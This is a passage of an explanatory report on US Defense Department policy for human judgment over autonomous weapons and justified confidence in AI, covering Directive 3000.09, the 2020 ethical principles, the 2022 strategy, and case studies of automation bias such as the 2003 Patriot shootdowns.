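# US Defense Department policy on human judgment and justified confidence in AI

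## The 2012 directive and the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was the first policy any country published on the subject. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it on November 21, 2012. Its central rule is that developers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023, as Paul Scharre pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated edition of the new text. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. Neither version defines "appropriate".

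The armed forces had used automatic weapons for decades before the department wrote its policy in 2012. The working group reviewed the department's past uses of autonomy, the lessons learned, and possible future uses, according to *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the United States submitted to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Advisers were also pressing the department to use more autonomy. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the services were making too little use of it, and listed among the obstacles "a lack of trust among operators" that an unmanned system would work as intended.

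Carter's own account, in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), is about blame. He recalled picturing himself in front of news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, with only the excuse that "the machine did it", which he thought immoral. He also wrote that the department would not use truly autonomous systems to apply lethal force, but the directive he signed permits such weapons if senior officials approve them.

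Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion, or under-trust, is the tendency to reject its output even when it is better than one's own judgment. Justified confidence, a phrase the department began using some years after the 2012 directive, is trust based on evidence of how a system performs in the conditions where it is used. None of these terms appears in the directive.

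### How the department classifies weapons

The classification depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The United States defended this approach again in a 2024 submission to the UN, arguing that technical criteria could become outdated as the field advances.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Israel's Harpy drone is an example, because nobody approves its individual attacks. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and homes in on a match.

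An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) lets people step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects US Navy ships from missiles, works like this in its automatic mode. At least thirty countries have supervised defences, as Sauer and Scharre noted in *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021).

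A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a Javelin missile, for instance, a soldier picks the target and the missile guides itself there. Such systems may also track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. An unmanned aircraft carrying such a weapon must not choose new targets if it loses contact with its operator.

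In principle, the same missile could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a crew uses it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected.

Under the 2012 directive, the permitted uses of a weapon depend largely on how it is classified. Semi-autonomous weapons may apply lethal force after the ordinary approvals. Supervised autonomous weapons may defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, but may not select human beings as targets. Other autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal means, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. Any other use requires a senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon before formal development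 and again before fielding. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

### What the 2012 text requires

The department first calls for verification and validation of hardware and software, which means checking that a system meets its specifications and does its intended job, and for realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their behavior in response to the weapon. The weapon must function as anticipated and finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. The 2018 American paper illustrates the time limit with an attack on an authorized target that becomes unintended because the parties agree to a ceasefire between the authorization and the strike. Testers must also look for unexpected behavior in complex surroundings and, after any later software change, check that the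 safety features still work.

In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch doubted that any test could recreate an enemy who adapts. The doubt is reasonable, because a trial tests a system against the countermeasures that the testers thought of, and a real opponent will look for others.

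The directive also requires the services to establish training, doctrine, tactics and procedures, and to review them periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The services must certify that operators have had this training. The American diplomats tied the requirement to past accidents, including the Patriot missile system's shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, and argued that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent such mistakes.

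To help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets", the interface between person and machine must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Because the interface only has to be clear to trained operators, it can comply even if untrained people find it confusing.

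The last requirement is that those who authorize, direct or operate these weapons do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not define "appropriate" here either.

The stated purpose of all this is to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The glossary's list of causes of failure starts with "human error, human-machine interaction failures, malfunctions, communications degradation" and also includes software errors, jamming and decoys. A breakdown between operator and machine therefore counts as a system failure, just as a coding error does. The 2012 text does not describe what such a breakdown looks like or how to detect one.

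### Why the standard is not a "human in the loop" rule

Writers on these weapons often ask whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these labels to the directive's categories, with a human in the loop of a semi-autonomous weapon, on the loop of a supervised one, and out of the loop of a fully autonomous one. The directive covers all three and bans none, so it does not require a human to be in the loop in every case.

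The directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop." Carter called it "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible" as a formula, because such machines are meant to act faster than people and often without any link to them. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, confirmed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional.

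The misreading is common nonetheless. In 2013, Human Rights Watch said the directive set a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force. CSIS found senior officers making the same mistake. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for defence against drones, said that policy required the military to keep a human within the decision cycle. Policy did not require this, and CSIS pointed out that the uses he had in mind were exempt even from senior review. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders took the review process to be a barrier to building autonomous systems at all.

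The Congressional Research Service describes judgment as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This does not mean approving each shot, and people can make many of those decisions well before an attack. At the design stage, engineers can program a weapon to operate only inside certain boundaries, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or to respond only to signals that civilian objects do not normally emit. Officials exercise judgment again when they approve a weapon for the field.

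The last opportunity for human judgment may come at launch. Horowitz imagines a missile with AI-enabled targeting in an air battle without working communications. A commander authorizes the use of force, and an operator fires. The missile then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys what it identifies, and nobody can call it back. In his view, both the commander and the operator have exercised human judgment, just as they would with today's radar-guided missiles. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) extends the idea to weapons that select specific targets the commander did not know about at activation.

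Ordinary strikes already work somewhat like this. Scharre observed in his interview with Frank Sauer that when a ship launches a cruise missile, some people plan the targets, others approve them, a commander authorizes the launch and somebody else may press the button. Those people, however, know which target they are attacking. The earlier a person makes the last human decision, the less they can know about what the weapon will encounter. The 2012 directive's main protection against this is its time limit on engagements; a limit on area followed only in 2023.

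### The dispute over "appropriate"

The 2018 paper contains a detailed official defence of the word "appropriate". It argues that the term is flexible because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every case. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between the functions of a single weapon, some of which a computer performs better than a person. Less human involvement may be more appropriate for the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, since the machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. The American diplomats expected more such cases as engineering improved.

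They also separated judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment". This is automation bias, though the paper does not use the term. A machine can also serve human intentions better by taking control away from the operator. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

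Critics accept that judgment matters but object that the standard has no content. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether a single operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet it, which cannot be determined from the text. Ten years later, the group complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. Even Scharre conceded much of this in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), saying that the directive lays out a process but does not answer what the department's policy is "when it comes to autonomy and human control". The standard is therefore hard to enforce, because it contains no threshold for officials to apply when they pass or fail a weapon, or for outsiders to hold the department to.

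Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic want "meaningful human control" instead. They call on states to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without it, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest. The clinic says "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. Human Rights Watch (2018) also argued that people should keep control over individual attacks because it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to blame a person for a robot's unforeseeable actions.

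The United States replies that states understand "human control" in different ways, and that control systems vary so much between weapons that lessons from one may not apply to another. It also argues that existing weapons treaties seek to protect civilians and do not treat control as an end in itself. Its diplomats answered that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so a commander is responsible for the decision to use force whatever the weapon. Horowitz adds that meaningful human control implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons have.

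The reply on responsibility is weaker than the rest. It establishes that somebody will be answerable, but the critics object that this person may have had no way to foresee the harm. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that followed the Geneva talks, made the related criticism that the paper assumes the weapons will do what a commander wants.

Both sides have discussed the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly, but switches it to a mode in which it engages threats by itself when more arrive than a person can track. In the American view, the commander who authorized the system and the operator who switched the mode have exercised the required judgment. Human Rights Watch left such defences out of its proposed ban because they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, against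 objects and not people, and it preferred to call them "automatic". But a Phalanx operating by itself is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so the critics can exempt it only by adding a second criterion, the predictability of the surroundings.

Now suppose that one operator supervises a dozen of these guns in an area that airliners cross. Even if the guns have passed their trials, the operator is certified, and the display is clear, the directive doesn't settle whether one person for twelve guns is an appropriate level of judgment. The answer depends on the context, and the directive leaves it to whoever approves the arrangement. The critics' standard offers some guidance, though it doesn't set a number either. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop, so the arrangement would fail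 once the operator could no longer follow what the guns were doing.

An operator who controls a single gun manually might still press the button every time the machine recommends a shot. This operator would pass a test of physical control even without exercising judgment, which is the strongest point in the American case. But the directive does not catch the problem any more reliably. It requires the department to design weapons that allow judgment and to train people to exercise it. Beyond the general duty of care, nothing in the 2012 text requires anyone to check whether the operator on watch is exercising judgment.

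## From ethical principles to justified confidence, 2019 to 2023

The 2012 directive applied only to weapons, so it did not cover software that sorts intelligence or recommends officers for promotion. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for all its uses of AI, and in 2022 it published a strategy for giving operators good reason to trust their systems. It reissued the directive in January 2023 and tied it to both documents.

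### The five ethical principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, drafted the principles. Secretary James Mattis had asked for them in 2018, as Klare (2019) reported in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The board, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, worked on them for 15 months. It consulted more than 100 experts, held two public listening sessions and received almost 200 pages of comments. It also tested its draft in a tabletop exercise and a classified session.

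The Defense Innovation Board published *AI Principles* on October 31, 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted a reworded version on February 21, 2020. The adopted principles, each a single sentence, require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department announced in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the principles would apply to both combat and non-combat functions. The board's supporting document explains what the board intended the principles to mean for builders and commanders, but Esper adopted only the principles.

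*Responsible* means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The board recommended keeping the directive's standard of human judgment, so the undefined word "appropriate" moved from weapons policy into policy for all military AI. The board compared a commander's decision to use a system with consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed, so commanders need training and information about how the system behaves. The board had also wanted people to remain responsible for "outcomes", a word that Esper's version omits. The omission matters when an operator follows every procedure and the system still does harm.

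*Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military does not seek fair fights, and it expected the principle to matter mostly outside combat. A program that learns from past promotions may repeat old prejudices when it recommends officers. Its builders would need to check the historical data, and the department would need to give officers a way to dispute their ratings. The board wanted targeting to be deliberately biased toward enemy combatants and away from civilians.

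The *traceable* principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. This wording can include operators and commanders, whereas the board's draft had mentioned only "technical experts". For builders, the board suggested datasheets that record where training data came from and which uses suit it. It also proposed logs of who used a system and for what purpose, which would help expose uses the designers did not intend.

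To be *reliable*, a system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and testers must examine its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. A commander who uses it for anything else loses the benefit of those tests. The board acknowledged that traditional testing methods are insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, and that for some predictive tools there may be no known right answer to compare the output with.

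*Governable* systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate them if they misbehave. The board's version mentioned "escalatory" behavior because opposing systems might react to each other too quickly for commanders to find a way out. The board pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices cross a set limit. But it did not insist that every system have a complete off switch. The department already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and the board thought a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. The adopted text contains no such reservation and, read literally, is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's example of a missile that finds its own target and cannot be recalled.

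### The origin of "justified confidence"

The phrase "justified confidence" entered the debate through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 and which Schmidt also chaired. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the commission's March 2021 final report, warned that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, operators will refuse to use them, commanders will not want them, and Congress and the public will withdraw their support. The commissioners were thus concerned mainly with a lack of trust, which they attributed to untrustworthy systems.

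In a passage quoted in a National Academies study for the Air Force (2023), the commission called for assurances, backed by evidence, that systems will perform as intended "when interacting with humans and other systems". It judged that the methods for testing older equipment could not provide these assurances and that the department needed "an entirely new type" of testing. The commission accepted that acceptable performance often involves a decision to take some risk, so it did not treat justified confidence as certainty.

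The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of the same study, distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence. Trust is an attitude of the operator and trustworthiness is a property of the machine, so an operator can trust a poor target-recognition program or distrust a good one. Justified confidence is trust based on evidence of trustworthiness, and that evidence has to come from the conditions of use. Tests run only in a desert in daylight, for example, would give an operator in a snowstorm little reason to rely on the program.

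In a memorandum dated May 26, 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, Department of Defense (2021), Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and set out six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the life cycle of AI products, the validation of military requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce.

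Hicks's tenet on warfighter trust covers the elements of justified confidence, though she did not use that phrase. It called for the department to educate and train its people and to establish a testing framework that included real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback. An algorithm confidence metric estimates how likely a program's output is to be correct, such as a score of 90 percent that an object is a tank. The score helps an operator only if the program is right about 90 percent of the time when it gives that score.

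The memorandum also created a working council, with members at the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent, to write a strategy. Hicks wanted the final version within 150 days, by late October 2021. The department finished it in June 2022, about eight months late.

### Warfighter trust in the 2022 strategy

The working council kept the six tenets in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (Department of Defense, 2022). It gave each tenet a goal and divided the work into "lines of effort", each with a lead office. The goal for warfighter trust is a standard level of "technological familiarity and proficiency" that lets system operators achieve justified confidence in AI.

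The tenet's line of effort on testing gives the lead to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office had just absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's earlier coordinator for AI. This official was to work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation on two main products:

- A framework for building tests into every stage of a system's life, with standards for documenting and reporting the results. It was to include guidance on turning the ethical principles into "testable conjectures", meaning statements that a trial could show to be false.
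- A toolkit for developers and testers, with practical guidance, templates for test plans and a library of metrics, some of them for trustworthiness.

Under this plan, testers find out how reliable a system is and how it fails before it is fielded. Training is supposed to teach operators the system's capabilities and limits. During operations, monitoring shows whether the system still performs as it did in testing, and confidence in it should fall if its performance does. User complaints can also reveal problems that the testers missed.

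The governance tenet covered some of the supporting work. Each military service and defense agency on the working council was to appoint or hire a lead for responsible AI. These leads had to find ways for users and developers to report concerns. They also had to send the chief AI officer an annual account of good uses of AI, failure modes and ways to reduce risk. The Under Secretary for Policy was to write responsible AI into the guidance for the department's budget planning, including the cost of monitoring and retraining systems after deployment.

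The weakest part of the plan is how operators respond to the evidence. Operators who are familiar with a system may still misplace their trust in it, because a long run of correct answers can lead them to stop checking. Testing can show how much trust a program deserves, but somebody still has to find out whether the people using it trust it to that extent.

The department delivered several of the promised tools. In November 2023 the chief AI officer released a Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use voluntarily to assess their work against the principles. In December 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

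Progress on AI acquisition and staffing was slower. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. In December 2023 the office found that the department had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. Hicks's memorandum had called for recommendations on acquisition within 120 days and a plan for managing AI talent by October 1, 2021. These audits dealt with management, so they do not show whether operators' confidence had become better founded.

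### What changed in the directive in 2023

The strategy had also required the Under Secretary for Policy to update or supplement Directive 3000.09 with guidance on the ethical principles. The reissued directive took effect on January 25, 2023. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the department also gave more routine reasons for the update: changes in its organization and in the world, and its requirement that directives be renewed periodically.

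The human judgment standard, the core definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the two-stage senior review stayed the same. The new text adds that any AI in these weapons must be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 strategy. Scharre explained in his annotated edition, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that before 2023 it was unclear how the principles and the directive related. Because of the new requirement, the strategy's work on trust is now relevant to weapons that use AI.

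The directive also now requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, whereas the 2012 version required them to "ensure" that it would. Scharre called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, given the limits of trials against an adaptive enemy. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient or who must have it.

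Other additions are stricter. A weapon must now keep its engagements within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, that match the commander's intentions. Its technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This rule is hard to meet with deep learning, which trains large neural networks whose reasoning is often difficult to explain. After fielding a weapon, the services must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

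The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. It assigns no corresponding task for human judgment, so officials may have a measurable standard for the machine but none for the person supervising it.

### Who conducts the senior review

Before a weapon enters formal development, it needs the approval of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

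Before development, the officials check that the design will allow appropriate human judgment when the military uses the weapon as planned. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans for testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the developers must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training together allow appropriate judgment. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

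This part of the process comes closest to checking how people and the machine work together. But it takes place before the weapon enters service, so it does not show how a tired or overconfident crew will behave a year later.

A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers but makes no decisions. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. It also advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. Scharre saw a real gap in the old directive, which described a review without making clear how to start one.

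The 2023 text largely keeps the 2012 exemptions from senior review. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment. It adds an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and target only equipment.

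The 2023 text widens the 2012 exemptions from senior approval for defensive weapons. Under the old rule, a supervised weapon had to be beside the people it protected, who could have shut it down by hand. It can now be elsewhere on a network, which allows more distance between the weapon and its supervisor. Scharre noticed that the added exemption for uncrewed vehicles, unlike the one for crewed vehicles, is not limited to local defence against sudden or massed attack.

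In return, programs must now document any claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Until 2023, a weapon could go through the whole acquisition process without anyone having to ask whether the directive required a review. The new text also makes clear that an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

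The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2012 a waiver required a request from all three approving officials, but under the new wording any one of the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews, or the vice chairman, can request it. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply.

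### One munition, two classifications

A flowchart in the 2023 directive helps program managers work out whether a weapon needs the senior review. A manager might apply it to a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area before diving on a target. In the basic version, an operator watches the video feed, picks out a particular armored vehicle and orders the attack. The munition then tracks the vehicle and steers into it.

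The first step in the flowchart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Here a person has selected the individual target, so the munition is semi-autonomous even though it guides itself. The program documents this and continues through the ordinary acquisition process.

Now suppose that engineers add a mode in which the operator marks out an area and the munition searches it for a certain model of tank, attacking the first one it recognizes. This mode makes the munition autonomous under the 2023 glossary, because the operator has chosen only a type of target, and the glossary excludes "a particular model of tank" from its definition of a specific target group.

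The munition needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding, because none of the exemptions applies. It hunts tanks, so it is not defending a base or a crewed or uncrewed vehicle, and its warhead is lethal and kinetic. Giving the operator a button to abort the attack would make the munition operator-supervised but would not exempt it, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The program also can't avoid review by keeping the original mode as an option, because a weapon with both modes also needs approval.

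In a case between the two, an operator sends a munition against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance drone has found. The munition still counts as semi-autonomous if it selects which tank to hit, because the operator selected the group. Scharre considered the definition of a target group the most significant clarification in the new directive.

The classification does not depend on how carefully the operator chooses targets. In the basic version, software may find the vehicles and mark them on the screen, and the operator may accept every suggestion after a glance. Even then, the munition remains semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

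### The secrecy of the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Officials became less forthcoming after the reissue, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official said the process had started but the details were "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon's review, and gave no explicit reason.

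Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a review covers a weapon's targets and the countermeasures its designers expect, and an enemy could exploit that information. That risk does not explain why the department would withhold the number of reviews, refusals and waivers, which would reveal much less.

Without such figures, outsiders cannot see how officials apply the published criteria, or whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because it left too little room for human judgment. This is a serious gap because the directive does not define "appropriate", and past decisions would be the best evidence of what the word means in practice. Even the 2019 statement is ambiguous, since the services may have proposed no weapons that required review, or officials may have placed every candidate in an exempt category.

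The question became more pressing in 2023, when Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The department does not disclose its reviews, so outsiders cannot check how it classified the armed systems.

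## Does the policy deal with too much trust and too little?

Even a complete public record of the senior reviews would not show how crews behave after a weapon enters service. One crew might approve every target the machine proposes while another leaves it switched off. The weapon could comply with the directive in both cases, because the standard requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment.

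Different critics have made different parts of this argument. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, partly because of automation bias. The brief covers human oversight in general and does not mention Directive 3000.09.

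John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) likened the directive to an older requirement that air and missile defences operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined either. In his experience, developers and users were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

More recent critics have extended the argument. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, cited the American standard and argued that armies should check whether operators were still thinking clearly with the machine's recommendation on the screen, as well as whether they followed the procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places the problem at the design stage, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system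 is in the field.

These critics worry mainly that people will trust AI too much. A paper from the London think tank RUSI makes the opposite complaint, that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster.

### One hundred choices

Suppose a program and an operator must decide 100 times whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The program alone would be wrong 10 times, and the operator alone 20 times. The operator sees the program's answer and makes the final decision. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling the program either corrects an error or creates one. The final number of errors is therefore 10, minus the wrong answers the operator overrules, plus the right answers the operator overrules.

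| What the operator does | Program's errors caught | Right answers overruled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrules selectively | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Overrules too readily | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Ignores the program | 8 | 18 | 20 |

The last row shows a hypothetical operator who is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the program is right. This operator catches the most errors but has the worst result.

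All four operators satisfy a rule that a human must approve each decision, but the result depends on which answers the operator overrules. The selective operator does better than either the program or the operator would alone, but only because the operator overrules more wrong answers than right ones.

A supervisor would need both numbers. An operator who caught three errors and overruled no right answers would also finish with seven errors, but would need different training from the one who caught five and overruled two. Somebody has to know the correct answers to get these numbers, which is often impossible in a war, though easy in a simulator.

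### How far the directive goes

The directive does more to address over-trust than some critics acknowledge. Its rules on interfaces, testing and training should help a crew notice wrong answers, but none requires anyone to count how many wrong answers the crew accepts.

The policy deals less with too little trust than with too much. The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements. A crew that ignores a reliable weapon may let an enemy missile through, but it does not cause an unintended engagement. The 2022 strategy's goal of justified confidence is broader, because evidence about a system can show that people trust it too little as well as too much.

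### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These were two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

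The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

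Only the third shortfall concerns trust. Operators who doubted the software would still have had an unreliable identification system and little information from other sources to check it against. The board nevertheless recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

Hawley traced the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and gave operators few points where they could intervene. The Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for manual control. After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

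An Army briefing reached a similar conclusion soon after the shootdowns. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

The loss of the F-18 shows how a human approval step can fail. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F-18.

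Hawley thought the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The directive's interface rules address this kind of mistake, because a clear display of the system's status might have prevented it. They offer less protection when an operator simply defers to the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

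The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question its identifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short. Soldiers left their assignments before they became proficient, and similar errors occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and the opposite habit

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same automatic functions as the Army's Patriot. Both can identify aircraft and fire without human input, while an operator retains the power to stop them. Kahn and colleagues compared the two services' manuals and training and showed that they used the systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. In the Navy, several sailors work on identifying each contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also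 warned in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

The directive does not say how much reliance doctrine and training should encourage, so either approach could comply.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

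*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the incident as a harmful case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the machine's output. The 2024 brief was more cautious. It stated that the crew did not seem to recognize the information, and it noted research that pointed to the design of the display and to confirmation bias. If the crew misread the screen, they did not knowingly reject what it showed. The case is good evidence that a sceptical crew can make a terrible mistake, but weaker evidence that this crew trusted the machine too little.

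### What officers think of AI

Surveys measure reluctance more directly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to find which ones change people's answers. The officers' trust depended on a combination of the system's technical features, how the military would use it and the oversight it would receive.

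In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that service members also questioned the merits of fighting alongside machines in an imagined war against a near-equal rival. He explained for West Point's Modern War Institute that he had varied nine attributes of the technology, including its use, results and oversight.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers can endorse technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. The number of systems the department fields is therefore a poor measure of trust in them.

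None of these surveys shows that officers trust AI too little. The systems were hypothetical, so the officers' opinions can't be compared with actual performance, and some of their doubts may have been sound.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers know which advice is correct. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

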